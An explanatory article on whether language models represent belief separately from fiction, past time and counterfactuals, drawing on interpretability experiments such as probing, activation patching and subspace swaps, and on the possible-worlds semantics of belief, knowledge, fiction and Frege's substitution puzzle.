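# Whether language models handle belief separately from fiction, time and hypotheticals, and why formal semantics treats belief as a distinct case

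## Telling belief from fact inside a language model

A belief report is a sentence about what someone believes, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue." Since people can be wrong, a text with a belief report can give one object two incompatible properties without contradicting itself. To follow the text, a reader has to keep Anna's version of the cup separate from the true one. A language model, a program that predicts piece by piece how a text continues, has to do the same.

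Capable language models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested several on passages of the form "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." One was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and inspect its internals. After seeing a few worked examples, it completed "Anna thinks the cup is" with the believed colour 98% of the time, and "In fact the cup is" with the true colour every time.

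Belief is only one context in which the cup can have a different colour. A cup that is now red may be blue in a painting, may have been blue yesterday, or may be blue in a supposition ("if things were different, the cup would be blue"). Phrases such as "in the painting" and "Anna believes" are context builders. Each opens a non-actual context, a stretch of discourse about something other than how things now are. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), compared nine such contexts, including dreams, films and reported speech.

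A model might separate Anna's belief from fact with a mechanism used only for belief, or with the same mechanism that separates what a painting shows from fact. We cannot tell which from its completions, because "blue" is the right word in both cases.

A language model might have a separate mechanism for belief. Philosophers have long treated belief reports as special, because replacing one name with another name for the same thing can turn a true report into a false one, and many neuroscientists think people use dedicated brain regions to reason about minds. If a model had such a mechanism, a researcher could disable it without affecting how the model handles what a painting shows or what was true yesterday. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed instead that language about beliefs, paintings, memories and suppositions all relies on one operation, which opens a "mental space" and puts values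 in it. If a model worked this way, damaging the mechanism it uses for paintings would also damage its handling of beliefs.

A model might also handle beliefs partly with shared machinery and partly with separate machinery. It could store "blue" in the same way whether the colour belongs to Anna or to a painting, but retrieve Anna's colour through a process it never uses for paintings. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) reached a cautious conclusion of this kind in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They compared stories about false beliefs with matched stories about outdated photographs and with snippets of Python code. They found that much of the machinery was common to all three, but left open the possibility of "additional belief-specific computations."

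### How a transformer processes the cup sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models that matter here, and every layer adds something to it. The vector for a given token after a given layer is called an activation.

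*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, using two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one token's residual stream into another's, but only from earlier tokens to later ones, while a multilayer perceptron works on each token separately. The heads within a layer run in parallel, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 40 in each of its 48 layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

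The model receives "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red. Anna thinks the cup is" and has to predict a colour at the last token, "is". The vector there starts as a generic vector for the word "is", with no colour in it, so attention heads must have brought "blue" over from earlier in the text.

Because information flows only forward through the text, the activations at "blue" and "red" are the same whether the text goes on to ask about Anna or about the world. The model can therefore select Anna's colour over the real one only at the question or after it. The activation at "blue" may still mark the colour as merely believed, but only experiments can show whether it does and whether the mark affects the answer.

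An activation with several thousand numbers can hold many pieces of information, which need not correspond to individual numbers. Similarly, two numbers can give a position on a map as distances east and north or, equally well, as distances north-east and north-west. Changing the north-east distance then leaves the north-west distance unchanged. A subspace is a small set of such directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes, and that layers can pass separate information to each other through separate subspaces. If a handful of directions encode the cup's colour at some token, a researcher who finds them can replace the colour and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

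### Reading an activation and changing it

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the text from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) is an early description of the method. Training the probe does not change the model, and the probe's accuracy measures only how well a flat boundary separates the classes at a given layer.

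Steele and colleagues probed Qwen2.5-3B on passages in which a cup is one colour in reality and another in a painting. Each passage ends with "Consider the cup." From the activation at that last "cup", one probe recovered the real colour 96% of the time and another recovered the painted colour 94% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible colours. Both colours could therefore still be decoded some words after the text stated them.

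A probe cannot show that the model *uses* what the probe finds. The word "believes" affects how the model represents the tokens after it, and a probe could detect that effect even if no completion depended on it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the large wave of probing studies to 2016–2019 and urge caution about what the mere presence of information in a network can prove.

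Researchers have to change something inside the model and watch the output to find out what it uses. Activation patching does this with three runs, which Lincroft and colleagues illustrate with landmarks. The first run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The second processes "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum run, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the same place in the Eiffel Tower run. If the completion changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If it stays "Rome", the information was somewhere else.

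The patch can be smaller than a whole activation. Sahin and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token of the prompt, and measured how far each replacement moved the logits towards the answer they had predicted. Repeating this for all 1,920 heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives a map of the heads that matter for a task, which can be compared with maps for other tasks.

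This work needs access to a model's activations, which companies do not give for the strongest commercial models. The patching experiments on belief therefore use open-weight models, mostly with 3 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Models of this size handle the cup passages well enough to study, though the smallest fail on harder versions.

### One swap, step by step

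Patching a whole activation transfers everything it encodes, including the colour, the object, the grammar and the position in the sentence. To transfer only the colour, a researcher needs to find the right subspace. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) devised Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) for this purpose in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, meaning after a change of axes.

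Geiger and colleagues use a toy network that computes whether two inputs are both true to show why the change of axes matters. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two neurons holds a mixture of both. Copying one neuron's value from another run can therefore give the wrong answer. Undoing the rotation, copying one coordinate and then rotating back gives the right answer every time.

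On the cup, the procedure goes as follows. Take a "blue" item, "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is", and a "red" item that differs only in the colour. Run the red item and save the activation at a chosen layer and token; call it $h_{\text{red}}$. Run the blue item as far as the same place, where the activation is $h_{\text{blue}}$, and replace it with

$$h' = h_{\text{blue}} + RR^{\top}(h_{\text{red}} - h_{\text{blue}})$$

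Here the columns of $R$ are a few perpendicular unit vectors, and multiplying by $RR^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace they span. The new activation therefore matches the red item inside the subspace and the blue item outside it. Steele and colleagues report that when the remaining layers run on this activation, the model's output changes from "blue" to "red". They call a subspace that holds the stated value in this way a value slot.

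To find $R$, the researcher starts with arbitrary directions, performs the swap on many pairs of items, and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent (repeated small corrections) to make the colour from the donor item more probable. The model's own weights stay frozen. The researcher then tests $R$ on items that were not used to find it. In the belief experiments, swapping eight learned directions, out of several thousand, was enough to fully control the completion, while swapping a random subspace had no effect.

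When Steele and colleagues did the same kind of swap for painted colours in Qwen2.5-3B, however, a single random direction switched the completion to the painted colour in 58% of cases. One learned direction did so in 88% of cases, two in 97% and four in 100%. A DAS success rate therefore means little without subtracting the rate for a random subspace.

Two results from Geiger and colleagues are reasons for more caution. They ran DAS on untrained networks that did no better than chance at their task. In small networks, DAS found no structure it could use to control the output, but when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, it could steer the output by searching through random structure. They also found a subspace in a trained language model that seemed to hold the relation "this word entails that one" and controlled the model's answers perfectly. Closer analysis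 showed that it split almost completely into two simpler parts, one for the identity of each word. A subspace labelled "belief" could likewise pass the swap test and hold something simpler than belief.

Turning "blue" into "red" shows where the model represents a colour, but the same swap could be done on a painted cup. The test begins to bear on belief when a researcher trains a subspace on other cases, such as paintings, and then applies it unchanged to Anna's belief.

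### Anna's beliefs and the model's own

These experiments test how a model keeps track of the beliefs a text attributes to a character, which is a separate question from whether the model itself has beliefs. A spreadsheet can keep customers' claims in one column and an auditor's findings in another without having beliefs of its own. Suppose a text says that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is actually red. Anna and the cup are both invented, so the cup's real colour, like Anna's belief, comes only from the text. A model that completes "In fact the cup is" with "red" has followed the passage and need not hold any view about cups.

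Belief and fact are harder to separate in role-play, because the model writes as the person who holds the belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, using 300 in-character answers for each. The model took on the characters' identities in 98% of its replies. The researchers then applied a probe for truth, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1, to falsehoods that the character would have accepted (for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves). The training had raised their scores by only 0.05. On this measure, playing a character changed what the model wrote but barely changed what it represents as true, though Sturgeon and colleagues grant that the probe may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to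 appear in text.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied models' own beliefs through their responses. They gave a model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, such as how probable it is that a patient has chronic kidney disease, or whether to test the patient for it. They then tested whether a single hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict some of the responses from the others. It could for highly capable models, and the predictions ranked the responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. They conclude that "belief" is a useful description of such models in these settings.

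A model could do well on that test and still handle Anna's belief exactly as it handles a painting. It could also have a mechanism used only for other people's beliefs, yet answer so erratically when speaking for itself that no single number would predict its answers. Steele and colleagues therefore take no position on whether any of the internal states they manipulate counts as a belief.

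## How possible-worlds semantics handles belief, possibility, time and fiction

Formal semantics is the study of what has to be the case for a sentence to be true, usually stated in logical notation. Its standard account of belief reports relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. In an example from von Fintel and Heim's MIT lecture notes, a certain desk has two coffee mugs on it but could have had more, so there is a possible world in which it does.

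"The cup is blue" is true at some worlds and false at others. Semanticists identify the proposition a sentence expresses with the set of worlds at which the sentence is true. Normally we evaluate a sentence at the actual world and the present time. After a context builder such as "Anna believes" or "in the story", we evaluate it at other worlds or times. The meaning of the context builder is a rule, or clause, that specifies which worlds or times to use.

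### A model with four worlds

Suppose that Anna's cup was blue yesterday. Overnight Ben painted it red, and Anna has not seen it since. She has never checked whether the rim has a chip (it does not). Someone has also written a story about the cup, in which it is blue and can talk. Four worlds are enough to compare the clauses:

| World | Cup yesterday | Overnight | Cup today | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
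| $w_0$ (actual) | blue | Ben paints it | red | no chip |
| $w_1$ | blue | Ben leaves it alone | blue | no chip |
| $w_2$ | blue | Ben leaves it alone | blue | chip in the rim |
| $w_3$ | blue | Ben leaves it alone | blue | no chip, and the cup talks |

At $w_0$, "the cup is blue" and "the cup talks" are both false today, but Anna believes the cup is blue and does not believe it talks. The truth of a belief report therefore cannot depend only on whether the embedded sentence is actually true. Contexts like this are intensional, meaning that swapping expressions that happen to pick out the same thing (here, two false sentences) can change whether the whole sentence is true.

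### The clause for belief

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka supplied the standard clause in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). "Anna believes that $p$" is true at a world $w$ just in case $p$ is true at every world compatible with what Anna believes at $w$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) writes it as

$$w \vDash B_a p \quad\text{iff}\quad w' \vDash p \text{ for all } w' \text{ such that } w R_B w'$$

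Here $w \vDash p$ means that $p$ is true at $w$, and $w R_B w'$ means that $w'$ is compatible with what the person $a$ believes at $w$. Logicians call a relation like $R_B$ an accessibility relation, and the worlds it leads to accessible worlds.

A world is compatible with Anna's beliefs if nothing in it contradicts them. She thinks the cup is blue, which excludes $w_0$, and she thinks cups cannot talk, which excludes $w_3$. The cup is blue at both remaining worlds, $w_1$ and $w_2$, so "Anna believes the cup is blue" is true. "Anna believes the cup has a chip" is false because there is no chip at $w_1$, and "Anna believes the cup has no chip" is false because there is one at $w_2$, so she has no opinion about whether the cup has a chip.

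Von Fintel and Heim ask their students why two similar clauses would be wrong. Both answers follow from the model. If $p$ had to be true only at *some* of Anna's belief worlds, she would believe that the cup has a chip and also believe that it has none. If her belief worlds had to be *exactly* the worlds where $p$ is true, she would not believe that the cup is blue, because it is also blue at $w_3$, which is not one of her belief worlds. She could believe it only if she had no beliefs about anything else, including whether cups talk.

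### Possibility, supposition, time and fiction

"It is possible that $p$" is true at $w$ if $p$ is true at *some* world accessible from $w$, and "it is necessary that $p$" is true at $w$ if $p$ is true at all of them. Which worlds are accessible depends on the kind of possibility. If we mean what the laws of nature allow, $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are accessible from $w_0$, but $w_3$, where the cup talks, is not. So it is possible at $w_0$ that the cup is blue, but not necessary, since it is red at $w_0$.

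A counterfactual is a sentence about what would be true if something else were. Stalnaker (1968) proposed evaluating "if A, then C" at a world where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. Zucchi's *Language and logic* works through this proposal with examples. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for closest to the actual one. In simplified form, his rule is that the counterfactual is true if C is true at all the closest worlds where A is true. *Ordering Semantics* presents this condition as shared by both theories for finite cases such as the cup model.

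The counterfactual "If Ben had not painted the cup, it would be blue" is about worlds where Ben does not paint the cup, which here are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. Of these, $w_1$ is closest to $w_0$, because the others differ from $w_0$ in the cup's colour and also in having a chip or a talking cup. The cup is blue at $w_1$, so the counterfactual is true. "If Ben had not painted the cup, it would have no chip" is also true, even though Anna has no opinion about chips.

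Some philosophers and linguists prefer a strict analysis, on which C must be true at *every* accessible world where A is true. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are accessible, the strict analysis gives the same result for the sentence about the colour but makes the sentence about the chip false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes the main objection. On the strict analysis, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" implies "If I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit", but the first can be true while the second is false. Lewis and Stalnaker avoid this result because the closest worlds where I strike the match without oxygen may be further away than the closest worlds where I strike it. The dispute is still open, and defenders of the strict analysis reply that such pairs sound much worse in the opposite order, which suggests that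 the set of accessible worlds changes during the conversation.

To handle tense, we evaluate sentences at a world and a time. "Yesterday $p$" is true at $(w, t)$ if $p$ is true at $(w, t - 1\text{ day})$. The world stays the same, so we check the cup's colour in $w_0$ yesterday, and it was blue.

For fiction, von Fintel and Heim start from the sentence "In the world of Sherlock Holmes, a detective lives at 221B Baker Street" and evaluate the embedded part at the world that the stories describe. They then make two corrections. First, the relevant worlds depend on what the stories contain at the world where we evaluate the whole sentence, since Conan Doyle could have put Holmes on Abbey Road. Second, there is no single world of Sherlock Holmes because, as Lewis pointed out, the stories do not settle whether Holmes has an even or an odd number of hairs when he meets Watson. The revised clause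 therefore requires the embedded sentence to be true at *every* world compatible with the stories.

This still admits too many worlds, because a story leaves almost everything unstated. Conan Doyle never says how many nostrils Holmes has, for example, but readers assume he has two. *Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) narrows the set to the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and that otherwise differ least from our world. An alternative version compares them with the world as the author's community believed it to be. In the cup model only $w_3$ qualifies, and the cup is blue there. The story never mentions the rim, but a world with a talking, chipped cup would differ from ours more than $w_3$ does, so the cup has no chip in the story.

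| Sentence | Where we evaluate "the cup is blue" | What determines this | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is blue | $w_0$, today | the default | false |
| Anna believes the cup is blue | all of $w_1$, $w_2$ | Anna's state of mind | true |
| It is possible that the cup is blue | at least one of $w_0$, $w_1$, $w_2$ | the laws of nature | true |
| If Ben had not painted the cup, it would be blue | $w_1$ | similarity to $w_0$ | true |
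| Yesterday the cup was blue | $w_0$, yesterday | the calendar | true |
| In the story the cup is blue | $w_3$ | the story, and similarity to $w_0$ | true |

### What the clauses share and where they differ

In every case we evaluate the same sentence, "the cup is blue", at one or more points other than the actual present. The result is still a claim about the actual world. Stalnaker asked how we can confirm a sentence about unrealised possibilities when we can gather evidence only in the actual world. Von Fintel and Heim answer a similar question by analogy with "My grandmother is sick", which is about a grandmother but also about the speaker, who has a sick grandmother. Similarly, "Anna believes the cup is blue" is about $w_1$ and $w_2$ only because those worlds fit the state of Anna's mind at $w_0$.

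The clauses differ in what can change a sentence's truth value. If Anna walks in and sees the red cup, $w_0$ becomes the only world in the model compatible with her beliefs. "Anna believes the cup is blue" then becomes false, while the other four shifted sentences remain true. If the story's author rewrites it with a green cup, only the sentence about the story changes truth value.

For counterfactuals, the speakers' interests matter too. W. V. Quine observed that we might say in one conversation that Caesar would have used the atom bomb in the Korean War, and in another that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we hold fixed his brutality or his technology. Lewis at first took closeness to be overall resemblance, but Kit Fine gave a counterexample in 1975. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true, although a world where a short circuit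 stops the missiles resembles ours far more than a world after a nuclear war. Lewis responded in 1979 with a ranking in which avoiding even a small violation of natural law matters more than approximate similarity in particular facts.

The number of points also affects which inferences hold. "Yesterday" leads to one point, so "Yesterday the cup was not blue" is true exactly when "Yesterday the cup was blue" is false. Belief usually leads to several, which is why Anna can fail to believe that there is a chip without believing that there is none. Counterfactuals behave like "yesterday" on Stalnaker's theory, which always selects a single world, but they need not on Lewis's, where several worlds can be equally close. Possibility differs from all of these because one suitable world is enough. It is possible that the cup is blue all over and possible that it is red all over, but not possible that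 it is both. But if Anna believes two things, the belief clause implies that she also believes their conjunction.

### Why knowledge implies truth and belief does not

The clause for "Anna knows that $p$" has the same form as the clause for belief but uses a different accessibility relation, $R_K$. A world is accessible if it is compatible with what Anna knows. Since nobody can know something false, Anna's own world is always compatible with what she knows there. $R_K$ is therefore reflexive, meaning every world is accessible from itself. So if $p$ is true at every accessible world, it is true at Anna's own world.

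The relation for belief is not reflexive, because people make mistakes. Anna lives in $w_0$, but her belief worlds are $w_1$ and $w_2$. The worlds compatible with what she *knows* are $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$, because she doesn't know whether Ben painted the cup. She therefore knows neither that it is blue nor that it is red.

Linguists call an attitude verb veridical if a report with that verb implies that the embedded sentence is true. They call it factive if the report *presupposes* that the embedded sentence is true, so that speakers take its truth for granted even when they deny the report. For example, "Anna doesn't know that the cup is red" still conveys that the cup is red, whereas "Anna doesn't believe that the cup is red" doesn't indicate whether it is.

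Logicians can add further principles about belief by putting conditions on $R_B$. The usual system, KD45, takes its name from four axioms:

| Axiom | Meaning | Condition on $R_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| K: $B(p \to q) \to (Bp \to Bq)$ | Anna believes what follows from her beliefs by "if … then" | none |
| D: $Bp \to \neg B\neg p$ | Her beliefs do not contradict each other | at least one world is accessible from every world |
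| 4: $Bp \to BBp$ | If she believes something, she believes that she believes it | transitive: if $wRx$ and $xRy$, then $wRy$ |
| 5: $\neg Bp \to B\neg Bp$ | If she does not believe something, she believes that she does not | Euclidean: if $wRx$ and $wRy$, then $xRy$ |

Axiom K follows from Hintikka's clause. Together with the standard rules of logic, it implies that Anna believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, which no real person does. The other axioms do not follow from the clause and have to be added. To check them in the cup model, suppose that Anna has the same beliefs at all four worlds, so that $w_1$ and $w_2$ are accessible from each. Each world then has at least one world accessible from it. Anna believes that the cup is blue at both $w_1$ and $w_2$, so at $w_0$ she believes that she believes it. She also believes that she does not believe the cup is chipped.

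The usual logic of knowledge, S5, also has K, 4 and 5, but replaces D with the stronger axiom T, $Kp \to p$, which makes knowledge imply truth. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1995), like many others, use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. Hintikka accepted axiom 4 for both but rejected 5 for knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places his logic of belief closer to KD4, which lacks axiom 5. Wolfgang Lenzen also objected to axiom 4 for belief.

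Combining the two standard systems can remove the difference between knowledge and belief. Suppose we add that Anna believes whatever she knows, and that whatever she believes, she believes she knows. Now suppose she believes that she knows the cup is blue, but does not know it. By axiom 5 for knowledge, she knows that she does not know it, so she also believes that she does not know it. Her beliefs now contradict each other, which D forbids. So if she believes that she knows something, she does know it. She believes that she knows everything she believes, so all her beliefs are knowledge and therefore true. Kraus and Lehmann stated this collapse in 1986. To allow Anna to be wrong about her cup, a logician has to weaken or drop one of the principles, and dropping any one is enough.

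### Whether formal semantics keeps belief apart

Since belief, fiction, time and supposition each have their own clause, it may seem that formal semantics keeps them apart. But the textbook tradition that grew out of Richard Montague's work around 1970 gives many of them one general form. Von Fintel and Heim write the meanings of "in the world of Sherlock Holmes" and "believe" as follows (lightly simplified):

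$$\textit{in the world of SH}: \ \lambda p.\ \forall w' \text{ compatible with the Sherlock Holmes stories in } w: p(w') = 1$$

$$\textit{believe}: \ \lambda p.\ \lambda x.\ \forall w' \text{ compatible with } x\text{'s beliefs in } w: p(w') = 1$$

The symbol $\lambda$ marks what the expression must combine with. Both expressions combine with a proposition $p$, and "believe" also needs a believer $x$. The same composition rule supplies the proposition in both cases. Von Fintel and Heim teach the fiction clause first and derive the belief clause from it, though they note that the account of belief came first historically.

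Hintikka intended his idea to cover much more than belief. In a 1969 passage quoted in *Notes to Epistemic Logic* (Rendsvig, Symons and Wang, 2023), he assumed that attributing any propositional attitude to someone divides the possible worlds into those compatible with the attitude and those incompatible with it. Memory, hope and desire fit the same pattern. *Introduction to Semantics* (Esipova, Theiler and Champollion, 2020) uses a four-world model for "Molly wants Richard to do his homework". The sentence is true if Richard does his homework at every accessible world and false otherwise.

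The accounts of fiction and counterfactuals overlap as well. A letter in the University of Manchester's *Letter of the month October 2018* (2018) shows that Lewis's theory of fiction was once a section of his book on counterfactuals. The final theory uses similarity between worlds, as his account of counterfactuals does, and one version also uses the beliefs of a community.

The possible-worlds analyses of belief and fiction also share a technical defect. If Conan Doyle had written in one place that Holmes has an odd number of hairs and in another that he has an even number, no possible world would be compatible with the stories. Every sentence would then be vacuously true at all compatible worlds, so everything would be true in the fiction. For this reason, the postscripts to *Truth in Fiction* warn against applying the analysis directly to inconsistent stories. Contradictory beliefs cause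 the same problem for Hintikka's clause, and axiom D rules them out by stipulation.

The logical differences do little to single out belief. A belief report does not imply that the embedded sentence is true, but neither does a sentence about a story, a hope or yesterday. Axioms 4 and 5 also hold for some context builders that don't involve a mind, although they seem to describe a mind with access to its own contents. They do exclude "yesterday", because a cup that was blue yesterday need not have been blue the day before. But all of KD45 holds for any context builder that leads to the same non-empty set of worlds from every starting world. Von Fintel and Heim's uncorrected clause for Sherlock Holmes is an example, because it always leads to the one world of the stories.

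Von Fintel and Heim also treat a person's belief system as a black box that sorts worlds into compatible and incompatible ones, and they leave its workings to psychologists and philosophers of mind. Their clauses for belief and fiction share a form but use separate accessibility relations, and so neither fact is evidence about whether people or language models process the two with the same machinery. The better-known argument for treating belief as special starts from a case that the clause for "believe" gets wrong, in which Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong without believing that Clark Kent is, even though they are the same man.

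## Why belief reports block substitution, and whether belief is alone in this

Lois Lane works with Clark Kent and admires Superman, but does not know that they are the same man. Swapping two names for the same man usually doesn't change whether a sentence is true. If Superman flew yesterday, then Clark Kent flew yesterday, since "yesterday" changes only the time at which we check what this man was doing. This swap seems to fail after "Lois believes". She believes that Superman can fly, but it seems false that she believes that Clark can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* calls this the problem of referential opacity. A context is referentially opaque if swapping two names for the same thing inside it can make a true sentence false.

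The German logician Gottlob Frege raised the puzzle in 1892. Lois would learn nothing from "Superman is Superman," but "Superman is Clark Kent" would surprise her, even though both sentences identify one man with himself. So the two names must differ in something besides whom they refer to, and belief reports seem to depend on that difference. This makes belief reports useful for predicting what people will do, for example that Lois will call for Superman rather than Clark if she falls off a roof.

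The argument depends on names, because swapping descriptions fails almost everywhere. Suppose Clark is now the only person on the newspaper's roof. "Yesterday Superman flew" does not imply "Yesterday the only person on the roof flew", if the description refers to whoever was there yesterday. *A Puzzle About Belief* (Kripke 1979) gives a similar case for necessity. It is necessary that the smallest prime is even, but it is not necessary that Jones's favourite number is even, even if that number happens to be 2. If belief reports blocked only swaps of descriptions, they would not differ in this respect from sentences about time or necessity.

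### Ralph and the spy

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, showed that opacity makes it hard to say whom a belief is about. In his example, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and suspects he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he regards as a pillar of the community. Both are Bernard J. Ortcutt, though Ralph does not know it. We can say that Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man at the beach is one. But Quine thought these reports were compatible only if neither, taken as a whole, was about Ortcutt. We then cannot say that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, although this is plainly true.

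That is a much stronger claim than that Ralph believes there are spies, which is true of most people. In logical notation, where $\exists x$ means "there is an $x$ such that", the two come out as

$$\exists x\,(\text{Ralph believes that } x \text{ is a spy})$$

$$\text{Ralph believes that } \exists x\,(x \text{ is a spy})$$

Quine rejected the upper formula as meaningless. If "believes that" is opaque, whether Ralph believes this man to be a spy depends on how we describe him, and $x$ does not describe him. Quine replaced the formula with a relation between Ralph, the attribute of being a spy, and Ortcutt himself. Ralph believes spyhood *of* Ortcutt, and this remains true whatever we call Ortcutt. Because of the day at the beach, Ralph also believes *of* Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine denied that Ralph therefore contradicts himself, because it does not follow that Ralph believes of anyone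 that he both is and is not a spy.

Philosophers call this kind of report de re ("about the thing") and the opaque kind de dicto ("about what is said"). Many sentences allow both readings. Someone who knows Clark's secret could point at him and truly say, "Lois believes he can fly." Swapping one name for another can make a report false only on the de dicto reading, so a person who accepts "Lois believes that Clark can fly" may have understood it de re.

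### What possible worlds leave out

Write $D$ for the set of worlds compatible with Lois's beliefs and $|p|$ for the set of worlds where $p$ is true. Hintikka's clause for belief then becomes

$$B_{L}\,p \quad\text{iff}\quad D \subseteq |p|$$

Kripke argued that names are rigid, meaning that a name refers to the same thing at every world where that thing exists. Since "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name the same man, "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" are both true at exactly the worlds where that man can fly, so $D$ lies inside both sets of worlds or neither. The clause therefore implies that Lois believes that Clark can fly.

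We could avoid this by letting the names pick out different people at Lois's belief worlds. "Superman" might mean something like "the caped man who rescues people", and "Clark Kent" something like "the shy reporter at the next desk". But Kripke pointed out that people can fail to swap two names even when they have no such descriptions to distinguish them. Many people who have heard of Feynman and Gell-Mann would describe each only as a leading physicist, yet they can still wonder whether the names belong to two physicists or one.

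The formula also shows why the clause makes believers logically omniscient. If $q$ follows from $p$, every world in $|p|$ is also in $|q|$. So if $D \subseteq |p|$, then $D \subseteq |q|$, and anyone who believes $p$ believes $q$. A necessary truth is true at all worlds, so the clause implies that everyone believes it. Everyone would therefore have believed Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2, even before mathematicians proved it in the 1990s.

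Stalnaker replied that people who seem ignorant of a necessary truth are really ignorant of which proposition a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) objects that a mathematician can understand every word of a conjecture, and how the words fit together, and still wonder whether it is true. Lewis suggested that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments, each of which obeys the clause, so someone can believe $p$ in one fragment and its negation in another. This explains some contradictory beliefs, but it explains mathematical ignorance less well, because someone can hold all the premises of a proof in mind together and still not see that a remote conclusion follows.

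In 1975 the logician M. J. Cresswell introduced the word "hyperintensional" for positions in a sentence where swapping logically equivalent expressions can change the sentence's truth value. Philosophers now use it for any context where swapping *necessarily* equivalent expressions can change the truth value. "Clark is Clark" and "Clark is Superman" are necessarily equivalent if names are rigid, because both are true at every world where the man exists. Lois believes only the first, so belief appears to be hyperintensional. Equivalent sentences can also affect belief differently when they contain no names. People told "You have a 40% chance of getting the job" are more inclined to expect success than people told "You have a 60% chance of not getting it."

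### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to give propositions parts. "Robin loves Batman" then expresses a structure containing Robin, the relation of loving, and Batman, in that order. "John is a bachelor or he isn't" and "44 is the sum of two primes or it isn't" express different propositions, although both are true in every possible world, because only the first has John as a part. This helps with logical omniscience but not, by itself, with the Lois case. If a name contributes only the person it refers to, "Superman can fly" and "Clark can fly" have the same parts.

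Frege's own solution was to distinguish a name's reference from its sense, which is the way it presents what it refers to. After "believes", he held, a name refers to its usual sense instead of to the person. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" therefore refer to different things inside a belief report, and we no longer have two names of the same thing to swap. Three kinds of sentence from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* cause difficulties for this view:

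- "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." The speaker's "I" gives no indication of how Alice thinks of the speaker.
- "Many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics." Each of them may think of Smith in a different way, so it is unclear which sense the name refers to.
- "Jack raced Jill, and Jack believes that she won." The pronoun takes its reference from "Jill", which is outside the belief report and refers to a woman.

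Fregeans have answers to all three. They can require only that Alice's way of thinking of the speaker be suitably related to the one the speaker has in mind, though they must then explain what counts as suitable. They can also drop the claim that a name's reference shifts in belief reports. In Quine's sentence "Giorgione was so-called because of his size", the name refers to the painter as usual, but we cannot replace it with his other name, Barbarelli, because "so-called" depends on which name is used. "Believes" might similarly depend on a name's sense.

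Another repair keeps Hintikka's clause and adds impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. At some of these, Superman and Clark are two men. If Lois's belief worlds are of this kind, Superman can fly and Clark can't at every one of them. The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to admit. If we admit all of them, Lois could believe that it is windy and rainy without believing that it is windy, and we could not use the clause to infer what else a person believes. If we exclude the obviously impossible ones, we need a way to decide which ones those are.

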